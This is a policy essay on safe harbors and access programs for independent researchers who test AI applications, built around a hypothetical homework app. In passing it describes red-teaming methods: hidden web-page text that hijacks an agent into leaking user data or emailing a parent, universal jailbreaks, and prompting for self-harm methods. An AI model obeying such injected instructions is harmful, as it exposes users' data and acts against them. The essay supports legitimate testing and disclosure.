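OpenAI's Researcher Access Program provides up to $1,000 of API credits, which recipients can spend on any of its public models within a year. According to the *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must belong to a university, another research organization or a nonprofit that conducts research. OpenAI checks that applicants are genuine and that their proposals fit its priorities. It reviews applications four times a year and usually issues the credits four to six weeks later, so someone who just misses the March review may wait until July or August.

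The credits would pay for a lot of testing. Rodriguez and colleagues needed only about $10 in model fees for their study of custom GPTs. Brackenby's tester could use the credits to have a model play the pupils and grade the app's answers, or to send the same messages to the app's base model if it comes from OpenAI. But she would still need a Brackenby account, and the credits do not change what Brackenby's terms forbid.

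OpenAI's researcher access program lists misuse and red teaming among its areas of interest, but recipients must still follow the company's usage policies. A researcher could therefore receive a grant to study misuse and have her account suspended for the prompts the study requires. OpenAI tells researchers who think it suspended them by mistake to appeal through its help center. It also asks applicants to read its policy on sharing and publication before they apply.

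Free credits could compromise a tester's independence, since OpenAI selects the recipients and covers part of their costs. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, takes no funding from AI companies, but even it uses large numbers of free tokens, the units of text that companies charge for. The conflict is smaller for someone who tests an application. If OpenAI's credits support a test of Brackenby, its maker has neither paid nor chosen the tester, though the tester might hesitate to blame the model.

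OpenAI's largest academic program is for scientists rather than testers. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reported in July that the company would give science and mathematics researchers access to its most advanced models through 2027 and let each invite four colleagues.

OpenAI also has a red teaming network of outside experts. Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, reported that OpenAI vets the members, commissions the work and decides who does it. Some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. They may well find serious flaws, but their work is not independent evaluation, because OpenAI picks the testers and the tasks.

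More people can take part in the Safety Bug Bounty, which OpenAI (2026) launched in March. It accepts reports of ways OpenAI's products could cause harm, such as hidden text that hijacks a ChatGPT agent and makes it leak the user's data. Such an attack must work at least half the time to qualify. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although the company runs private bounties for some. In its biology program, for example, OpenAI doubled the reward to $50,000 for a "universal jailbreak" that defeats its biosafety challenge.

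Anthropic's programs are similar. Its External Researcher Access Program offers free API credits for research on AI safety and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), but according to a 2025 description by Anthropic, it does not give access to unreleased models. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, covers security research on the company's own websites and apps. It excludes third-party systems and adversarial testing of Anthropic's models. Researchers must not publish a flaw until Anthropic gives them written notice. The company says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing, but it sets itself no deadline.

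The May 7, 2026 version of Anthropic's public bug bounty likewise excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, though Anthropic invites people to email it about these problems. Its promise not to sue covers only research that follows the bounty's policy, so it is doubtful whether the promise protects someone who emails in a jailbreak.

In fields such as cybersecurity, where the same answer can help an attacker or a defender, Anthropic may let people apply for access with relaxed safeguards, as it does through its Cyber Verification Program. This helps people who need the model's unrestricted answers for their work, but it doesn't help someone find out what a fourteen-year-old would see in a homework app.

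A March 2024 comparison by Longpre and colleagues listed bug bounties at both Google and Meta, and a researcher access program at Meta but not at Google. Either company may have changed its arrangements since.

### Promises from application companies

Application companies do not seem to run access programs for people who study how their products treat users. Those that have a policy for outside testers tend to limit it to security flaws. GitHub, whose Copilot coding assistant uses models from several providers, promises not to take civil or criminal action over good-faith violations of its bug bounty policy. It also gives researchers a limited exemption from its other site policies.

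GitHub has an unusually helpful rule for reports that affect other companies. It may pass on the technical details, but only after telling the researcher and getting the other company's commitment not to take legal action against her. If Brackenby's maker had the same rule, a tester who found a flaw in the underlying model could get the information to the model's provider with much less risk. The rule would not help her if the provider had already noticed the test in its own logs.

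CodeAI, an education organization, resembles Brackenby's maker more closely. Its disclosure policy offers a safe harbor for vulnerability research on the systems it owns and lists. People may report a suspected flaw in an unlisted system, but they need written authorization to test for it.

### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and colleagues argued that selective programs are a poor substitute for a general permission to test. In informal conversations, other researchers gave them the strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants get access, while people without connections might never hear back. They also worried that companies would favor researchers who shared the companies' values. At least one practice has improved, because OpenAI now says it will email applicants after reviewing their applications. But OpenAI still decides who gets access, and the researchers it rejects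 are no better off than before.

Under one proposal, AI companies would make two commitments. One is a legal safe harbor, in which a company would promise not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research under its disclosure rules. The company would treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, bring no claim under Section 1201, and waive any terms that restrict the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

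The technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts. A company that adopted it would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith researchers, offer a transparent appeal, and reinstate anyone it had wrongly suspended. It would also promise not to limit research because the results might hurt its interests.

Researchers, in turn, would have to test only the systems the company had listed, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They could not damage systems or deliberately read other people's data. A tester who made Brackenby fetch another pupil's essay would have to stop, report it at once, and delete her copy.

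The proposal's most important condition is that a company could not be the sole judge of whether research was done in good faith. In 2024 Anthropic and Meta reserved that decision for themselves, so a researcher could follow every rule and still lose her protection if the company disliked her report. Under the proposal, protection would depend on what the researcher had done and could later justify, not on her job, so a journalist or a parent could qualify as easily as a professor.

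A company's promise of safe harbor can't prevent a criminal prosecution. Knowingly generating some kinds of images is illegal in certain places, whatever the reason. Longpre and colleagues recommended that governments provide guidance or safe harbors for testing that involves such images.

Protecting researchers' accounts is harder than promising not to sue, because the company has to recognize researchers before or soon after its automated systems flag them. One option is to let universities and nonprofits approve researchers. Each organization would have its own API keys and answer for any misuse of them. Meta has used the University of Michigan as an intermediary in this way for research on its social media data. The other option is a better appeals process, with published criteria, a deadline for replies and reasons for each decision.

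Having an outside institution vet testers might suit small application companies particularly well. One university could do it for twenty homework apps whose makers have no staff for the job. The university could also keep the list of test accounts secret, revealing an account only when a company was about to close it, so that the company would not know which conversations a researcher was grading. A small company might still refuse to let outsiders approve its users.

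OpenAI adopted part of the proposed legal safe harbor. After reading an early draft, it extended its existing promise to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope remained somewhat unclear. Anthropic has not made a similar change. Its 2026 bug bounty still leaves the judgment of good faith to the company's "sole determination" and excludes the model's replies.

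No major provider appears to have adopted the technical safe harbor in full. OpenAI accepts appeals through its help center but decides them itself. Many prominent AI companies pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by six of the proposal's authors, repeated that none of the seven developers they had studied offered comprehensive protection. The brief argued that the remaining gaps forced researchers either to wait for unresponsive access programs or to risk losing their accounts.

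### HackerOne's standard text

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that companies on its bug bounty platform can adopt. It resembles the legal half of the 2024 proposal. A small company could adopt it instead of hiring a lawyer to write one, so its exact wording could affect many applications.

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* covers only systems that the company adopting it owns or controls, and only findings that researchers send to that company before its program closes. A tester who publishes her results without reporting them to the company therefore gets no protection. Read literally, the statement also doesn't protect a tester who spends three months grading transcripts and finds that the company has closed its program in the meantime. HackerOne says in its guide to the text that a company may not withdraw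 the protection retroactively, but the company could answer that the protection never applied to research she had not yet reported.

The first promise exempts the research, "on a limited basis", from any terms of service or usage policies that could interfere with it. This should exempt Brackenby's tester from the bans on scripts and false details, but it is less clear whether it exempts her from a benchmark clause. The statement defines research as accessing or using a system to test it or fix its flaws, which does not include publishing a table of scores. The statement also does not set a date after which she may publish.

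The second promise is that the company will not sue her or report her, even if she bypasses technical protections. Account suspension isn't mentioned. If the company closed her account for breaking a rule it had exempted her from, she would have a good argument for getting it back, but no appeals process where she could make it.

Under the third promise, if someone else takes legal action against the researcher, the company will help make it known that she acted in good faith. She has to ask for this help. The company only has to share information it already has, and it does not offer to pay her lawyer.

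The definition of good faith is broader than the one in the Justice Department's 2022 policy, which covers only security flaws. It includes testing for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which covers bad advice to a distressed pupil. The researcher must design the work to avoid harm and use the results mainly to promote the security or safety of the system or of "those who use such AI system".

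That last phrase may exclude studies of harm to people who are not users. If an employer uses an AI product to rank job applicants, the applicants are not the product's users, so a study showing that it ranks older people lower may not promote any user's safety. A company that wanted to help would surely accept the study anyway, but one embarrassed by it could cite the wording to reject it.

The statement tells researchers to ask the company about doubtful cases but doesn't say who settles a disagreement. HackerOne's guide says that the company should not decide alone, and that if the two sides can't agree, they should look to accepted practice. Adopters' own policies would be clearer if they included that sentence from the guide.

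The table compares the statement with the 2024 proposal and Anthropic's bug bounty.

| | Longpre and colleagues' proposal | HackerOne's statement | Anthropic's bug bounty, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers harmful replies and jailbreaks | Yes | Yes, if the program lists the system | No |
| Who judges good faith | Not the company alone | Unstated, though the guide says not the company alone | Anthropic alone |
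| Protects the account | Yes | Not expressly | Not expressly |
| When the researcher may publish | Usually 90 days after reporting | Unstated | After Anthropic's written confirmation |

Few companies, if any, have publicly confirmed that they use the new text. HackerOne named no adopters when it announced the safe harbor. New programs on its platform get its older safe harbor for conventional security research by default, but their owners have to turn on the AI version. Programs that turn it on display a badge, which doesn't widen the list of systems that people may test, so a researcher should check that the list includes the chatbot and not just the company's website.

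Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but the AI safe harbor field is empty in the May 2026 record of its bug bounty. This is weak evidence that Anthropic had not adopted the safe harbor text. Johnson asked OpenAI and Anthropic for comment in January, and neither replied before he published.

### Whose permission is still missing

Suppose Brackenby's maker adopts HackerOne's text and lists the whole app as open to testing. In the statement's final limit, which matters most here, the adopter declares that it is "not able to authorize AI research on third-party AI systems" and that its promise does not bind third parties. Brackenby's base model is a third-party AI system, and nearly every message a tester sends will reach it.

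| Test | What the maker can permit | Whose permission may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Enter a false birth date and see which settings appear | The whole test | Probably nobody's |
| Send pleas for help in Polish slang to a filter rented from another firm | Use of the app | The filter company's, if its terms restrict testing |
| Hide instructions on a web page to make the app email a parent | Use of the app and its email tool | The model provider's, if it regards this as bypassing a guardrail |
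| Press the app for methods of self-harm | Use of the app | The model provider's |
| Repeat the tests with Brackenby running inside ChatGPT | Use of Brackenby's tools | OpenAI's |

Model providers' own programs do not give researchers permission to test other companies' applications. Anthropic's disclosure policy excludes both other companies' applications and adversarial testing of models, so an adversarial test of an application built on its model is excluded on both grounds. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty covers OpenAI's products. It includes some risks from MCP, a standard way to connect a model to outside tools, but participants must comply with the terms of any third party involved. Researchers must therefore get permission from the model provider and the application's developer separately.

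Anthropic observes a similar boundary when it looks for flaws itself. Its published principles for reporting vulnerabilities in other people's closed-source software apply where it has obtained authorization to do the research.

The gap also gives the maker a reason not to adopt the text. The provider may cut off the maker over what the maker's users do, so the maker could lose access to the model by inviting researchers to jailbreak Brackenby. A provider that adopts the same text for its own chatbot doesn't face this risk.

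A provider could remove most of the difficulty with one clause in its commercial terms. The clause would let customers authorize good-faith testing of their own applications, and their authorization would count as the provider's too. The provider could exclude attempts to obtain weapons instructions, require the customer to keep a list of test accounts, and ask for a copy of any finding about the model. Until a provider adds such a clause, the tester's safest course is to get written permission from both companies or to limit herself to messages an ordinary pupil might send.

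### What evaluators promise in return

Companies are more likely to permit testing if they know what testers will do with the results. The AI Evaluator Forum, a body for outside evaluators, has written a standard for them, AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Under requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they find.

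The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is dated August 27, 2026 and has separate rules for security vulnerabilities. The policy defines a security vulnerability as a reproducible flaw that people widely agree is undesirable, that attackers could soon exploit to cause harm, and that has a feasible technical fix. This includes the most severe safeguard failures, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce will generally tell the developer first and then wait no more than 60 days before publishing, unless both sides agree to a delay and the developer is making a real effort to fix the flaw.

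The second category, behavioral flaws, covers most of what a tester would look for in Brackenby, including flattery, manipulation and poor responses to mental distress. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the company. It considers whether the flaw can be fixed, whether the company is likely to fix it in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public or just keep customers from choosing a safer product.

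Under this policy, Transluce would normally give Brackenby's maker up to 60 days' notice before publishing a trick that makes the app leak pupils' essays. It might give no notice before publishing a finding that the app mishandles one distressed message in 200. The difference is reasonable because publishing the trick would help thieves, while publishing the failure rate would mostly help parents. If Transluce thought a security flaw might also affect other products, it could warn their developers and the platforms that host them, which would be useful when twenty apps share a model.

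Transluce also makes exceptions. It may withhold details that would mainly help people do harm, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent it from following its usual practice. It may give no warning to companies that lack a disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or that have a record of retaliating against researchers.

That last exception gives companies a reason to protect testers, and it could work well on large providers. It is harsher on a small company that has no policy because nobody there has thought of one. If Brackenby leaked essays, publishing without warning would harm its pupils as much as its maker. The exception is optional, so Transluce could and should still warn the company in that situation.

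Neither the standard nor the policy gives an evaluator permission to test. They may make permission easier to obtain, and a company could make following AEF-1 a condition of a safe harbor in its terms. Evaluators' deadlines may still conflict with companies' rules. For example, someone who finds a flaw in Anthropic's website can't both publish after 60 days and wait indefinitely for written confirmation.

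### The companies' objections

Providers tend to prefer assessments they arrange themselves. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading AI developers, described how its members use third parties to confirm safety claims and add expertise "where appropriate". These assessments cover the dangerous capabilities of frontier models and the safeguards against them. Even if companies greatly expanded this work, it would not cover applications such as a homework app.

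One objection to a broader permission is that criminals would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbor protects only people who followed the rules, so an impostor who sold stolen data or spread malware would have no defence. This reply is convincing for the legal safe harbor, since a company that suspects an impostor can still investigate and sue. It is less convincing for the technical safe harbor, because a user whose account is left open could obtain instructions for making a pathogen before the company discovers the bad faith.

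Vetting people in advance deals with that danger, and the providers already do it. OpenAI confirms that grant applicants and their institutions are genuine, and Anthropic has its Cyber Verification Program. However, vetting excludes many capable outsiders, so it would make sense to reserve it for the most dangerous subjects. Testing how Brackenby responds to a sad teenager, for example, doesn't give a stranger information they could misuse.

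The cost of reviewing reports is a stronger objection, particularly for small companies, and many reports are poor. Anthropic warns bug hunters that it may close false or theoretical reports generated by automated scanners or AI. Brackenby's maker might have to take an engineer off other work to answer reports. It could limit the burden by requiring a transcript, the date and the number of attempts, and by capping the messages each tester may send. A legal safe harbor costs much less if the company promises only not to sue and remains free to ignore bad reports.

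Thorough evaluations cost testers money. An article in Tech Policy Press proposed that frontier AI companies pay into a common fund for independent assessments, so that no evaluator would depend on the company it was assessing. The fund would support work on general-purpose models, and application companies would need a separate fund.

Companies also fear that researchers will publish a flaw before anyone can fix it. For ordinary software, a waiting period of 60 or 90 days addresses this fear. For a wrapper, the same period may suit either the app's maker or the model provider, but not both. Brackenby's maker can rewrite its system prompt in an afternoon, but if the fault lies in the base model, it can only add a filter and wait for the provider to fix the model. The researcher could publish the app's failure rate once the maker has had time to respond, and withhold the exact prompts until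 the provider has fixed the model or the agreed period ends.

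## Could legislation protect or require outside testing of applications?

A law could bind both Brackenby's maker and its model provider, which one company's promise cannot do. Legislators could protect testers, void contract terms that forbid testing, or require companies to give researchers or auditors access. By December 2026, American lawmakers had focused mostly on audits, mainly of the few companies that build frontier models, the most capable models available.

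### Protecting the tester

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts how the state should govern AI. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the group (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) wrote that developers cannot fully understand the risks of their own models. Outside evaluators number in the thousands, come from more varied backgrounds than a company's staff, and have no commercial ties to it. The group found that terms of service often prohibit safety research, and it supported a safe harbor like those that protect people who test conventional software.

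Their report deals mainly with frontier models. Applications appear in it chiefly as products whose makers need to hear about a model's flaws.

Three months later the legislature passed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The law protects certain employees who warn of dangers, but not outsiders who find the same dangers by testing the product.

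Other states have done no more for testers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviews ten bills from seven states. Four of the bills, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut, are now law. None of the ten contains a safe harbor for authorized security research that uses a frontier model. The review covers people who use a model to look for vulnerabilities in another system, which is not what Brackenby's tester does. But the duties it describes all fall on large developers, and none gives an outsider permission to test a product. Michigan's bill excludes "evaluating the foundation model" from its definition of deployment, which helps only developers that test their own models.

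These laws could even make testing slightly harder. Disclose.io infers that a developer with a legal duty to guard against cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse an ambiguous request. For example, a model might refuse to write harmless hidden instructions that a researcher wants to put on a web page to test whether Brackenby follows them. Connecticut's law reduces the problem by defining a cyberattack as access without authorization, so a test that the system's owner has approved is not a cyberattack, but the definition does not stop the developer from treating the test as misuse.

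The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill in Congress, included a safe harbor for research on social media. It would have protected researchers who used scripts to collect data, created research accounts or gathered data donated by users, provided they took care with privacy. Brackenby's tester needs much the same methods. But Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, pointed out that the bill probably excluded generative AI, and asked Congress to add it. The platforms they named were OpenAI's API and the cloud services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so their version might still have needed extra wording to cover applications built on those platforms.

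They also reported that several AI companies had said they would not change their policies until the government forced them to. If that is still true, it is a good reason to prefer a statute to another open letter.

### A safe harbor that small companies could live with

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed conditions for a safe harbor that legislators or companies could adopt. Like the 2024 proposal by Longpre and colleagues, it would protect testers from lawsuits and account suspension if they followed published rules, disclosed flaws responsibly and left sensitive information alone. Testers would not get blanket immunity, and in a dispute they would have to show they had met the conditions.

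The proposal also covers professional auditors, who might lose far more in a lawsuit than they earn from an audit. A company whose share price fell after a critical report might sue the auditor, and fear of being sued could keep auditors away from the riskiest systems.

Brundage and colleagues warn against leaving a liability gap, in which nobody is responsible for harm that an audit should have covered. An uninvited test could create a similar gap. Suppose a tester's hidden instructions make Brackenby tell a real parent by email that his daughter is in danger, and he has an accident while rushing to her school. If the law shielded the tester completely and the maker could blame the test, the father might recover nothing. A statute could prevent this by blocking only the companies' claims against a tester.

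The proposal is for frontier developers, and *Frontier AI Auditing* does not directly address companies that build on their models. The legal half would be easy to extend to those companies. Brackenby's maker would not have to run a program or vet anyone. The 600 messages in the earlier example cost it about $12, and a cap on volume would keep the bill small. The maker could still sue impostors, as it could under a voluntary safe harbor, and a rule against publishing whole system prompts would protect its trade secrets.

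The protection against suspension is harder to apply to a company with three employees. The law shouldn't make such a company leave a suspicious account open while it finds out who the user is. The company could more easily comply with a duty to restore the account within two weeks after the tester produces a test plan that predates her messages.

The statute would also have to cover every company whose terms apply to the test. If it protected the tester only from Brackenby's maker, the model provider could still cut off the maker's access because of what the tester typed. A ban on such retaliation would matter more to the maker than to the tester, who would lose only an account.

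### Voiding the terms that forbid testing

The Consumer Review Fairness Act already voids some bans on publishing reviews, whether imposed by application companies or model providers. No comparable American statute seems to void bans on testing itself. Newman and Sawicki propose voiding a range of one-sided terms in generative AI contracts, such as caps on damages and clauses that make users pay for copyright claims. They did not study bans on testing, but much of their argument also applies to such bans.

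They reject the milder remedy of telling users more clearly what they are agreeing to. Few people read terms, and in one experiment they cite, disclosing unenforceable terms made people more likely to believe the terms were binding. They also doubt that voiding a term is enough. Since 1872, California has voided most noncompete clauses, which stop employees from joining a rival. Employers kept putting the clauses in contracts, and research suggests that the unenforceable clauses still deterred workers. Some states therefore fine employers for each worker who receives a void clause.

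A benchmark clause that is already void could deter a researcher in the same way. Unlike most workers, a university researcher can ask a legal office what the clause means, but the office may be even more cautious than she is. A penalty that got the clause removed from the contract would therefore help her more than a legal opinion that it was probably void.

Legislators would need to set fines for small companies carefully. If a law set a penalty of $50 per user and Brackenby had 8,000 pupils, its maker would owe $400,000 for a sentence it may have copied from another app's terms. A warning and 30 days to delete the sentence would achieve nearly as much. The law could then reserve heavier penalties for companies that ignored the warning, or for a provider that required its customers to include the sentence.

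That last possibility matters because of flow-down terms. If a statute voided Brackenby's ban on jailbreaking but left the provider's contract unchanged, the maker might have to choose between deleting the ban and keeping its promise to the provider. The statute would also need to void the provider's requirement to include the ban.

Lawmakers could make a ban on testing unenforceable against anyone who meets the conditions of a safe harbor, and void benchmark clauses in consumer contracts without conditions. They should not void every ban outright, because the ban on security testing also applies to thieves. Privacy and trade secret rules would still apply. A company with no enforceable ban could usually still close a tester's account, so voiding terms works best alongside some protection for the account.

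Newman and Sawicki expect reform to come more easily from the states, or from laws about particular problems, than from one federal statute covering every one-sided term. A Senate bill by Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, for instance, would void only arbitration clauses and class-action waivers, and only for a new type of claim about misused data. Agencies could also write rules, but they can easily abandon them. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed banning terms that restrict free expression, including negative reviews, in contracts for financial products. It withdrew the proposal that May.

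### Audits of frontier developers

Of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, only the Illinois law requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In Congress, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have greatly expanded such audits, IAPP's *A view from DC* explained in June. In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which also included independent audits. One of its sponsors said it was aimed at only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

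Trahan has since revised that bill, and two others have joined it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three at the start of December, when none was law. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
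|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates the models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Federal safety standards | None that bind | Approval required before release | Models must meet government standards |
| What it covers | Frontier AI | Frontier AI | Frontier AI, including models used only inside the company |

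Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy says the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check developers' work. Under the bill, officials with legal powers could examine a model before anyone outside the company had used it. They could do far more than Brackenby's tester, though their examination would not cover Brackenby.

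The same is true of a White House plan. Hashim and colleagues report that a body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor chosen by the developer is not independent in the stricter sense and will not have access to the system prompts and filters that the developer's customers add.

The state laws also mostly address harms much larger than those an application like Brackenby is likely to cause. The thresholds that Disclose.io describes are typically more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A homework app could mishandle every distressed pupil who used it for a year without reaching these thresholds.

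Supporters of stronger federal rules have mostly asked for the same kind of audit. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organizations sent a letter asking the Senate to require independent audits of advanced models. They also said child safety rules for chatbots deserved attention, but did not ask the Senate to protect uninvited testers.

One part of the SAFE AI Act could still affect applications, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If Brackenby's model sent a school a false report about a pupil, the provider might have to pay. It is too early to say whether providers would respond by requiring customers to test their products properly or just by writing stricter terms.

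### Europe's access rules

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give vetted researchers data for research on systemic risks in the EU, which include harm to minors and to people's mental well-being. A national regulator vets the researchers, who must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. The regulator then asks the platform for the data. The platform can seek changes to the request if complying would expose trade secrets or weaken the security of the service, but it cannot refuse just because the results might be embarrassing.

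The rule applies only to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. By the end of 2025 the Commission had not designated any standalone chatbot. OpenAI had reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature, and the Commission was considering whether to designate it. A chatbot inside a designated platform can also come under the Act. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of Grok, the xAI chatbot on its platform.

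If Article 40 covered ChatGPT, a vetted researcher could ask for records that no outside test would reveal, such as how often distressed teenagers saw a helpline number. She would still not have a general right to test ChatGPT by posing as a teenager. Article 40 would not cover Brackenby, which will never reach the threshold of 45 million users.

The Act does let a regulator punish a company for terms that obstruct research. A separate part of Article 40 requires large platforms to let eligible researchers collect data that is already public. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several violations, including terms that barred those researchers from scraping its public data.

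The EU's AI Act applies to companies of every size but gives model providers and application companies different duties. Providers of general-purpose models must give technical information to the companies that build on those models, and providers of the most powerful models must also test for systemic risks. Brackenby's maker would count as the provider of an AI system, and its duties would depend on what the system is for. For many chatbots, the provider only has to tell users that they are talking to a machine.

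Brackenby might have to do more if schools used it to evaluate what pupils had learned, because the AI Act treats that use as high-risk. Helping a pupil with an essay at home probably falls outside that category. Even for high-risk education systems, the Act generally lets the company check its own compliance without an outside assessor. The EU planned to apply these duties from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

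Anyone who believes a company has broken the AI Act can complain to a national authority, so a tester could report what she found. But the Act does not protect her from a claim that she broke the app's terms to find it.

The code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, contains the closest thing to a safe harbor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test their most powerful models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody qualified. They also agree to give suitable outside evaluators free access to the models after release.

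The code forbids legal or technical retaliation against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. Evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. The company can set a disclosure timetable, but normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms cover several of the conditions in the American proposals, and a regulator can check whether signatories comply.

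The code does not help Brackenby's tester much, because each provider sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, the tests concern systemic risks from the model, and application companies do not sign the code. However, the clause on retaliation is short, and legislators could easily copy it into a law that covered applications.

### Requiring small companies to submit to tests

Some American laws already regulate applications directly. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and applies to the company that offers the chatbot, whether or not it built the model. The company must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and publish details of it. From July 2027 it must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. An early version of the bill would have required regular audits by a third party, but legislators removed that requirement.

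Brackenby might be a companion chatbot under the law, though this is debatable. It is a tutor with a name and a friendly manner, and it remembers that a pupil failed a test last week. If it does qualify, a tester can compare its replies with its maker's published protocol, a clearer standard than her own opinion of a good answer. However, the law does not give her permission to make this comparison. It also lets people sue only if a violation has injured them, so she could not sue over a bad reply to an invented pupil.

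Since 2023, New York City has required employers to get an independent bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools, and to publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, because it lets employers judge whether their software is covered. But since they can so easily decide that it is not, the law produces little public evidence.

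California legislators have also considered certification. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) explained that SB 813 would have set up voluntary testing panels for models and applications, with some legal protection for companies that took part. The bill stalled in 2025. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the sponsors of SB 813 and another bill, AB 1405, said they were amending the two to set standards for independent assessments.

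Brundage and colleagues warn that giving companies broad protection from liability in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. A small company would have a strong incentive to buy the cheapest certificate that qualified it for the protection.

A serious audit could cost more than the company can afford. If one cost $50,000 and Brackenby charged $6 a month, the maker would need a full year's fees from almost 700 pupils to pay for it. The result might soon be out of date, since the maker can rewrite its system prompt the next day. Auditors would also need to see the prompt, the filters and perhaps pupils' conversations, which creates risks to trade secrets and privacy that an outside test avoids. It is also unclear how much an audit would reveal. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations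 often fail to measure what assessors want them to, and that it is hard to predict how people will use a system.

A cheaper approach could follow American housing law. Fair housing groups send pairs of testers, alike except for race or some other trait, to ask about the same apartment with no intention of renting it. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that a Black tester could sue a landlord who had falsely told her that nothing was available, even though she had only been testing. In 1987 Congress authorized federal money for private groups that do this work.

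A state could pay a university or a consumer group to test homework apps, and require the apps' makers to allow the tests. If the testers sent 600 messages to each of twenty apps and spent two minutes grading each reply, the grading would take 400 hours. The makers would pay only for the messages. The testers would use invented pupils, so they would not need any real child's data. They also would not need to see the apps' system prompts.

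The state would choose these testers, which would keep out impostors but also some of the people most likely to find problems. The state might also be reluctant to fund a test of an app that its own schools had bought. A parent or journalist who wanted to test that app would still need a safe harbor.
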